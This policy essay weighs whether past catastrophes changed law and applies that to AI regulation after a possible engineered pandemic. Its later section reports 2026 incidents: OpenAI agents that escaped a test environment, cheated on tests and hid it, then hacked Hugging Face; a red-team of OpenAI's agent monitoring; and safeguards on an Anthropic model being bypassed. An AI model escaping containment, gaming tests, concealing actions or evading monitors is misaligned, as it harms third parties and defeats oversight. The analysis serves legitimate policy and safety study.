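Countries might well respond differently. The political scientist Lauri Peterson reports in The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* that extreme weather leads only highly functioning democracies to act on climate change. Nohrstedt and colleagues found no such pattern in disaster preparedness, and several less democratic countries, including Burundi and the Philippines, made some of the larger improvements. If Peterson's result applied to AI, the United States and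 Europe might tighten their rules while China did not, and American companies would then say the rules were helping China take the lead.

Better statistics on how natural disasters affect policy may be coming. UUCSS Lab's *Enabling climate-resilient development* describes a project to estimate how more than 10,000 disasters between 1970 and 2022 affected national policies. The project will analyse policy documents by computer, which should be more reliable than asking governments to assess their own policies.

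In Switzerland, 3 of 13 major floods (23%) helped to bring about a fundamental change in flood policy, and that figure could serve as a starting estimate for now. The equivalent after an engineered pandemic would be a fundamental change in biosecurity policy. The chance of that should be higher than 23%, because the disaster would be new and people would have caused it. Strict limits on frontier AI should be less likely than a change in biosecurity policy, because legislators would have to go beyond biosecurity and regulate a more general technology, but nobody has measured how much less likely.

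## What past catastrophes changed, how fast and for how long

Famous catastrophes are a biased sample for judging how often disasters change the law, but they can show what happens once a government responds. Four questions matter for AI: how soon the rules came, how widely they applied, whether they dealt with the last disaster or with worse ones to come, and how long they lasted. Of the responses below, only the treaty that protects the ozone layer and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident did well on all four. In both cases, people had prepared most of the response before the shock.

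### Three Mile Island and the reactors nobody built

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant drain from a reactor. An indicator light wrongly showed the valve as closed, so the operators misunderstood the problem, and part of the core melted. The accident killed nobody at the time and released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

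Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45%. Support recovered for a few months, then fell again after a report on the accident brought it back into the news. A similar shift in opinion would probably do less for AI regulation, because most Americans already support it.

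The response to the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came fairly quickly. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which already licensed every reactor in the country, got new leaders and hired 146 inspectors. In June 1980, Carter signed a law that required emergency plans and raised the penalties for breaking safety rules. The industry acted sooner than Congress, and by December 1979 it had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their performance so that badly run ones face pressure from their peers.

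These rules covered the whole industry, but they mostly corrected what had gone wrong in 1979, such as poor training, confusing control rooms and the lack of evacuation plans. None of them limited how many reactors a company could build, but safety rules can do an industry great damage without banning anything. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* cites a 1995 study which found that the stricter regime had wiped out over 90% of the profits that existing plants could expect from staying open.

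The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stayed strict for about fifteen years. The Nation, a left-wing magazine that wants tighter oversight, reports that the Republicans who won Congress in 1994 moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half. One senator threatened to gut the commission unless it went easier on the industry, and by the late 1990s its fines had dropped sharply. The NRC still had inspectors and the same law to enforce, but they enforced it less.

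Sources still disagree about whether the Three Mile Island accident stopped the United States from building reactors. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) write that it "halted the growth of the US reactor fleet" and estimate that more nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. But Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* traces the industry's troubles to the early 1970s, when demand for electricity looked uncertain, finance was hard to get and coal was taking a growing share of the market. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered.

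The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other 60% of the cancellations came after the accident, and nobody knows how many of those reactors the utilities would have cancelled anyway. The two explanations also overlap, since the new safety rules raised costs that a healthier industry might have been able to pay. The accident probably ended projects that were already in trouble. Even at the plant where it happened, the undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today.

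Three Mile Island is a weak precedent for a disaster that halts AI, because investors were already losing interest in nuclear power before 1979, whereas they are eager to fund bigger AI models. Equally strict rules would probably slow AI much less than they slowed nuclear power.

### Chernobyl's two treaties, and Fukushima's none

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. It did not disclose the full extent of the damage until late August. Yet within five months of the explosion, governments had negotiated two binding conventions.

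Countries adopted two conventions after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. One requires a country to warn others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other commits countries to help one another when an accident happens. They responded to Moscow's silence about the accident, which had angered neighbouring countries. Neither sets rules for building or running reactors. Countries didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it left each government to regulate its own plants.

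The Option Space attributes the speed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference that Western governments had called. Negotiators without such a body usually take much longer. The 1997 treaty banning landmines took 14 months even under a procedure designed to be fast, and the Law of the Sea convention took nine years.

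AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. If it had one, the most likely result within five months of an AI-assisted outbreak would be a rule requiring governments to tell each other when a model had helped someone make a pathogen. Governments would find the rule useful, but AI companies could comply with it and still build more capable models.

Three Mile Island led to no treaty, because the harm stayed in Pennsylvania and the American government could fix the problem alone. But it did lead to the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators formed an international association that copied INPO's system of mutual inspection. A response to a small accident can therefore become the model for responding to a large one. If AI companies set up a serious inspection scheme after a minor incident, governments might well adopt it after a pandemic.

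The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 got the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that the two conventions adopted after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gap in international law. Fukushima also harmed other countries far less than Chernobyl did.

Some governments went much further at home. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* describes Japan's nuclear industry as "sharply curtailed" after the accident. Within a week of the tsunami, Germany, which the accident had not harmed, ordered its seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. At the end of June its parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

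Germany's nuclear phase-out after the Fukushima disaster is the best precedent here for strict limits on a technology. Germany adopted the limits in less than four months, applied them to every reactor in the country, and aimed them at the danger of a meltdown rather than of a tsunami, which Germany hardly faces. But it was returning to an old plan. A government that included the Green Party had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had weakened it a few months before the tsunami. The country already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, a party that represented it, and a closure date that people had argued over for a decade. It could also buy electricity from its neighbours or burn more coal.

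Even this case has complications. A court later ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it ordered one of the plants to shut. Japan, where the accident happened, has moved back towards nuclear power and in 2025 dropped its aim of relying on it as little as possible.

### The ozone hole had a treaty waiting for it

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for ten years, with considerable success. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases.

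The ozone hole had no identifiable victims, but people feared it might cause cancers later, so the Montreal Protocol was meant to prevent future harm. Its first version required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required a full phase-out. Every country has ratified the treaty, and together they have eliminated 98% of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990.

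According to The Option Space, the ozone hole mattered so much because nearly everything else needed for an agreement was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had spent years on the negotiations, and governments had signed a framework treaty two months before the discovery. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, had developed alternatives that it could sell at a profit, so a ban would hurt it less than its competitors. The Montreal Protocol also included the threat of trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. The Reagan administration disliked regulation but pushed for a strong agreement because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing.

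An AI treaty could start with modest testing duties and tighten them later, much as the Montreal Protocol started with a 50% cut. Finding a substitute would be harder. A refrigerator works just as well with another gas, but nothing else does what a frontier model does, and the company with the best model would lose the most from a limit. The problem is a little easier in biology, because a company could sell verified laboratories a restricted tool that did most of what they wanted. A firm that already had such a tool might support a law requiring its competitors to restrict theirs.

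### September 11 and the plan that already existed

The attacks of September 11, 2001 brought laws more quickly than any other shock in this section. Within a week the president signed an authorisation to use force against those responsible. The Patriot Act, which gave the government wider surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks, with one senator voting against it. Congress created a new agency for airport security in November and a Department of Homeland Security a year later.

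The Patriot Act became law six weeks after the September 11 attacks, too soon to have been written from scratch. The Justice Department had asked for several of its surveillance powers in the 1990s, and Congress had refused. The attacks left the proposals largely unchanged but reduced the number of legislators willing to vote against them.

A lot of the security law that followed was aimed at methods attackers had already tried. In December 2001 a man on a flight to Miami tried to set off a bomb hidden in his shoe. From 2006 until 2025, most passengers at American airports had to take off their shoes. The broader powers have also lasted, though Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. The new agency and the new department still exist, and two decades later presidents were still using the 2001 authorisation of force against groups that did not exist when Congress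 passed it.

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003, 18 months after the September 11 attacks, is the clearest case of officials using a shock to do something they already wanted. If Anyone Builds It compares it to a ban on superintelligence, and the comparison is stronger than it first looks. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act in 1998, so the plan was already law, in a sense, and lacked only the political support for a war. The public did not need proof to suspect him. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, 69% of Americans thought it likely that he had been personally involved in the attacks. Iraq had little or no part in them, so people could also come to believe, without proof, that an AI company was involved in a pandemic.

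The comparison fails partly because the people who wanted to invade Iraq were running the government, and those who want to halt frontier AI are not. AI companies also have many donors and employees in the United States, whereas Iraq had none.

A shock of this kind helps officials carry out the plans they already have. After an engineered pandemic, an American government that wanted more money for biodefence, faster AI research and a tougher line on China could get all three without passing any limits on AI. The September 11 precedent is therefore at least as good evidence that a pandemic would speed up AI development as that it would lead to a ban.

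### What COVID-19 has changed so far

The SARS coronavirus spread in 2003, and two years later WHO members strengthened the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on reporting outbreaks. Ebola in 2014 led to no new binding agreement, but COVID-19 led to two.

The first was another revision of the health regulations, which WHO members agreed on June 1, 2024, more than four years after the WHO had declared an international emergency. The revision was meant to improve how countries share information and work together in an outbreak, according to UK Parliament. It took effect in September 2025. Changes to these regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, according to South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

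The second, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, is a treaty of that kind, and it has gone badly. According to WHO, members decided to negotiate it in December 2021 and adopted it on May 20, 2025. They got the votes by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Until they agree on the annex, countries cannot put the agreement into practice.

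NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains what divides richer and poorer countries. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to get data on a new pathogen immediately, as they did in January 2020, when Chinese researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus and vaccine work could begin. Poorer countries remember that rich countries then got the vaccines first. Many of them want anyone who uses the data to sign a contract guaranteeing them a share of what comes of it. Rich countries have already accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO. They object to making researchers sign before seeing the data because they think it would slow the science.

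One compromise would let anyone use the data but require a contract before a company could sell the resulting product. A lawyer for a group that supports the poorer countries told NPR that these countries would then lose their leverage, because a company could "just say no" when the WHO approached it five years later.

In May 2026 the WHO's members gave themselves another year to finish the pandemic agreement's annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). In July the African countries and the European Union proposed rival models, and the negotiators chose neither. At the ninth round of talks in November, the African group still insisted that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits were "two inseparable pillars", according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). The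 target is now May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). Countries would then still have to ratify the agreement, so it cannot come into force until well over seven years after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

The agreement is meant for the next disaster, but the dispute over it is partly about the last one. An AI treaty could easily stall in the same way. Countries with no frontier AI companies would ask what they would get in return for giving up the chance to have one, and access to the best models might be worth more than access to vaccines.

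The United States has reduced its cooperation with other countries on pandemics. In July 2025 it rejected the revised health regulations because, according to HHS (2025), the American health department, they would let the WHO order "global lockdowns". The WHO can only recommend such measures. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO after 78 years. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) blames the organisation's handling of COVID-19, including a report that rejected the idea that scientists had created the virus. Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reports that American officials had still not worked out how to replace the early warnings of outbreaks that other countries used to share.

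The pandemic moved American policy away from international health rules, the opposite of what advocates of those rules had hoped for. The same could happen with AI regulation. If a regulator or a testing institute had approved a model that later helped an attacker, some politicians would want a stronger regulator and others would want to abolish it.

Spending to develop pandemic drugs, tests and vaccines was also still falling in 2024, and budgets were cut heavily in 2025, according to a report described by Cullinan (2026) in *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19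 vaccines. The board, which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, ends this year.

According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, American health agencies asked in July 2026 for $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for the next emergency. If their funding stays flat, they will get about $20 billion, or 38% of that. Agencies usually ask for more than they expect to get, so the true shortfall may be smaller. Still, the gap is larger than one might expect six years after a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars.

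### Attention fades, but some powers stay

Two older theories explain why some of these changes lasted and others did not. The economist Anthony Downs set out the first in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs thought that public attention to most domestic problems goes through the same cycle:

1. A problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interested groups notice it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem if it tries hard enough.
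3. People find out what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines, as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest get bored.
5. The problem drops out of the news, with occasional revivals.

Not every problem goes through this cycle. Downs expected it for problems that most people do not suffer from themselves, whose causes also benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting enough to hold attention. During a pandemic, the disease would not meet the first condition, since nearly everyone would suffer. Once the outbreak was over, the danger from AI would meet the first two, because nobody would be suffering from the *next* AI-assisted attack and more than a billion people would still be using the products that a strict law might restrict. The third stage could therefore come quickly.

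The economic historian Robert Higgs made a nearly opposite claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He studied the two world wars and the Great Depression, and argued that the American government gained new powers in each crisis and gave up only some of them afterwards, so its power grew from one crisis to the next. People call this the ratchet effect.

Higgs gave several reasons why government powers do not fully return to their earlier level after a crisis. Officials and companies come to depend on them, courts approve them and set a precedent, and the public gets used to them. Governments in a crisis also prefer giving orders to raising taxes, because the cost of orders is harder to see. Higgs, a libertarian, regretted this, but a supporter of AI regulation might welcome it, since it implies that a law passed in a panic could stay in force afterward.

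The theories conflict less than they seem to, because Downs was writing about attention and Higgs about power. Downs also noticed that agencies set up during the second stage usually survive the fifth. Neither theory explains every case here. American security law fits Higgs very well, while pandemic preparedness funding and the WHO Pandemic Agreement fit Downs. The nuclear rules after Three Mile Island partly fit both, because the agency and the law survived while enforcement weakened.

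How long these changes last seems to depend on who bears the burden and who defends them. Airport security delays each passenger by only a few minutes, so hardly anyone organises against it. The nuclear rules cost a small number of companies most of their expected profits, and those companies kept lobbying until a Congress agreed with them. Nobody defends preparedness funding in years without a crisis, and Congress must renew it annually, so it can lapse without being repealed.

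A licensing law for frontier AI would most resemble the nuclear rules, because a few rich companies would bear the cost and have a strong reason to keep fighting it. On that comparison, it might stay strict for ten or fifteen years, which would be plenty of time if the greatest danger comes soon. It could last longer if licensed companies came to like a rule that kept out new competitors. A government might also want to keep its power to decide who could run the most powerful models, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Higgs would have found that alarming, and people who want AI licensing should probably worry about it too.

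### Which responses would have come in time?

How much the delays matter depends on how fast AI is advancing. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than all its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

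Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up. From this they calculate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Simple extrapolations from recent trends then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

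Forecasts like this can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. METR's own range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and if the true figure is near the bottom, the new dates would look much too early. But it is reasonable to ask what would follow if the new dates are right.

Suppose the shock came on January 1, 2027, and governments then moved exactly as fast as they did after past catastrophes. For COVID-19, the response time starts on January 30, 2020, when the WHO declared an international emergency. For the ozone layer, it starts with the report of the hole.

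| Past response | Time after the shock | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|
| Germany orders its oldest reactors to shut | Under a week | January 2027 |
| US authorises force after September 11 | One week | January 2027 |
| Patriot Act | 45 days | February 2027 |
| Germany votes to end nuclear power | Under 4 months | April 2027 |
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | June 2027 |
| US nuclear industry founds INPO | About 9 months | September 2027 |
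| US law on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island | 15 months | April 2028 |
| Invasion of Iraq | 18 months | July 2028 |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 months | May 2029 |
| WHO members agree revised health regulations | 52 months | May 2031 |
| WHO members adopt the Pandemic Agreement | Nearly 64 months | April 2032 |

If the deadline is the end of 2027, the first six responses in the table would have come in time. Of those, only the two German decisions limited a technology. The others gave a government more power, made countries share information or left an industry to inspect itself. The ozone treaty, the most admired response on the list, would have arrived well over a year late. The American ban on funding the riskiest pathogen research took about six and a half years, longer than any response in the table.

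These dates are also too early for an engineered pandemic, because the push for AI rules would start only once people believed that AI had played a part. People knew within hours that September 11 was an attack. If it took a year to connect the outbreak with AI, every date would be a year later, and even a German-style emergency order would not come until January 2028.

Slow responses are much less worrying if the danger is further off. If the superhuman researcher came in 2033 instead of 2027, every response in the table would be in time, though the Pandemic Agreement would still lack its annex and its ratifications. A late rule would also still help against another outbreak. A law on DNA synthesis screening passed in 2031 would make attacks harder in 2032, provided that humans were still in control.

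An emergency order to stop training larger models could also give legislators time to pass slower, permanent rules. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so such an order would push the deadline back. Germany did something similar in 2011, when the three-month shutdown gave its parliament time to pass the permanent law. But the German government already regulated nuclear plants and issued the order under an existing law, although the court later ruled against it over one of the plants. The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI, so a president would have to stretch emergency powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the companies would sue within days.

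## What AI incidents have led to so far

Several AI systems caused scares in 2026, and these incidents are the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI scares lead to AI laws. The biggest came in July, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's computers. Nobody doubted that AI had done it, and politicians in both parties were alarmed. Four and a half months later, Congress had passed none of the main bills on the dangers of advanced AI.

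### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some agents escaped their sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that two of its most advanced models were responsible. OpenAI had not yet released one of them.

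*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports later testimony on the scale of the incident from Chris Painter, president of METR, which investigated it. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had worked out how to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter described the break-in as "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

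It was quickly clear that AI was responsible, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own evaluation and the company disclosed it. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later accused OpenAI of withholding important details and complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack. Much more could remain in dispute if a company suspected that its chatbot had helped a murderer and didn't disclose it.

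### A bill two days later

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

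The text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department could issue an emergency order once it had determined that a system had done one of these things outside structured testing:

- It sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
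- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and so caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, while the largest companies could afford to defy an order for much longer.

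This bill predates OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, although news reports connected the two. The draft that Lieu's office published is stamped the afternoon of July 13, eight days before the disclosure. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), also cites an episode from June, in which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" to restrict two Anthropic models. The bill is a good example of Kingdon's policy stream, because the sponsors already had a proposal when the break-in gave other people a reason to pay attention to it.

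The bill may not even cover the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI was not yet offering to anyone. The government's lawyers could argue that the bill's exception for testing ends when the agents leave the test, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide.

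The bill fits an engineered pandemic even less well. If a chatbot had helped the attackers, far more than 10 people would be dead, but the department would have to determine that the model's own conduct caused the deaths, and the company would say that the attackers caused them. Most biodesign tools would probably fall outside the bill because they cost too little to develop and earn too little. The department would have to revise the definitions every year with biological dangers in mind, and could widen them. But a shutdown order would have no effect on copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

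Both parties could support the bill partly because it requires so little. It would not stop a company from training a bigger model, for example. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Moran as saying, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." One group that endorsed the bill argued that developers with good brakes would be able to go faster. ControlAI, which wants much stronger measures against superintelligence, backed the bill as a first step.

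In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it has not passed by early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu will be in a better position to help it by then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party takes control of the House in January. At an event on December 1, he told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated," and promised a separate bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*).

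### Letters, a hearing and an argument about China

Senator Hawley opened an investigation on September 10, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. He demanded internal communications and technical details by October 1, and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

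New publicity seems to have prompted these letters more than the attack itself did. METR had published its investigation in late August, and two days before the letters became public, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hawley cited that warning. A report similarly revived interest in Three Mile Island, and an investigation into the origin of a pandemic could renew attention to the pandemic.

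Altman declined to appear at the Senate hearing on September 30. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing law on negligence and defective products might already allow some claims. But criminal law usually depends on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to an agent that acts by itself. Ohm suggested strict liability for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay whether or not it was careless.

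The senators disagreed about China, though not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet and social media so severely, would let rogue AI agents run loose.

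Gallego's point about rogue agents is a good one, since they threaten any government that wants to keep control. It does less to address the worry about speed, because China could supervise its agents strictly and still build better ones. But that worry applies mainly to a pause. Keeping a working off switch and reporting incidents within 15 days take a company very little time, so senators who fear China could vote for both. If they treat every AI rule as a step towards a pause, even clear proof that AI caused a disaster might not change their votes.

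The timing was also poor. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. Congress also has a long record of failing to regulate technology. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group proposed spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little about it. A bipartisan bill to protect children online has stalled repeatedly.

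On September 29, the day before the hearing, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Because the president can veto a bill, Lieu's promotion will not be enough to turn one into law.

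### Laws that already existed

The break-in led to lawsuits against OpenAI that did not depend on Congress passing a new law. On September 29, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued under California's law on unauthorised access to computers. It is not asking for money, but for a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it accepted that the break-in was serious. On November 16, the state of California also sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

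By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to restrict a model's access to the market and to fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law.

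The Commission can consider fines within five months because European legislators finished their law before the incident. A lawsuit over a pandemic would threaten an AI company much more than either of the California cases, because bereaved families could demand damages. But they would have to prove that the company's model contributed to the deaths, whereas the involvement of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident doesn't have to be proved.

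### A company that acted first

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, publicly because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic was responding to the risk of an attack, since nobody had used the model to attack the public.

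The federal government responded too, mildly at first. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes a June 2 order meant to strengthen the country's cyber defences after models like Mythos had exposed their weaknesses. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier because it might have hurt American competitiveness. The final order invited companies to give the government early access to certain models and, according to The Washington Times (2026), said explicitly that it should not be read as a licensing requirement.

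A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reports.

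The American government's most forceful action on AI in this period came before the break-in, when nobody had died. It came three days after the release of Fable 5 and required no new law. The government therefore seems more likely to issue an emergency order against a particular model after a pandemic than the lack of a licensing law would suggest.

A second order of this kind might not have the same effect. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American, and a company that learns to check nationality could keep serving its American customers. The controls also unsettled other countries. According to Politico, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had to ask American diplomats to push back on talk that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology the rest of the world relies on.

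Anthropic's restraint provided some extra time, but the company itself decided how much. It withheld the first model for about two months and then released a similar one. If the safeguards had failed in a way that helped someone make a pathogen, a recall three days later could have been too late.

### What changed and what did not

The table separates proposals from measures that took effect. Two of the measures came before the break-in.

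| Response | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview (April) | Company's choice | A similar model went on general release in June |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models (June) | Order under an existing law | Lifted after 18 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law | Still in committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of frontier AI | Proposed law | Not passed |
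| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed law | Not passed |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Six companies have signed |
| Private and state lawsuits against OpenAI | Cases under existing law | Filed in September and November |
| European Commission investigations | Inquiry under an existing law | Reportedly about to open |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring of its agents | Company's choice | In use |

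OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest case of a company changing its practices. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR described gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own agents. When the tests began, OpenAI did not monitor the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. By October it was monitoring every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This addressed the problem that had embarrassed the company, much as the nuclear industry improved operator training after Three Mile Island.

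On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model so that it could work on security and alignment. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by only two or three days.

Four and a half months without a federal law is weak evidence that no law will come. Congress took 15 months to pass its main nuclear safety law after Three Mile Island. If a scare like this one had a 50% chance of leading to a law within two years, spread evenly over that time, the chance of a law by now would be only about 9%, so we should not expect one yet. The delay is a little stronger evidence against a law than this calculation suggests, because attention is greatest in the first months, and those have passed.

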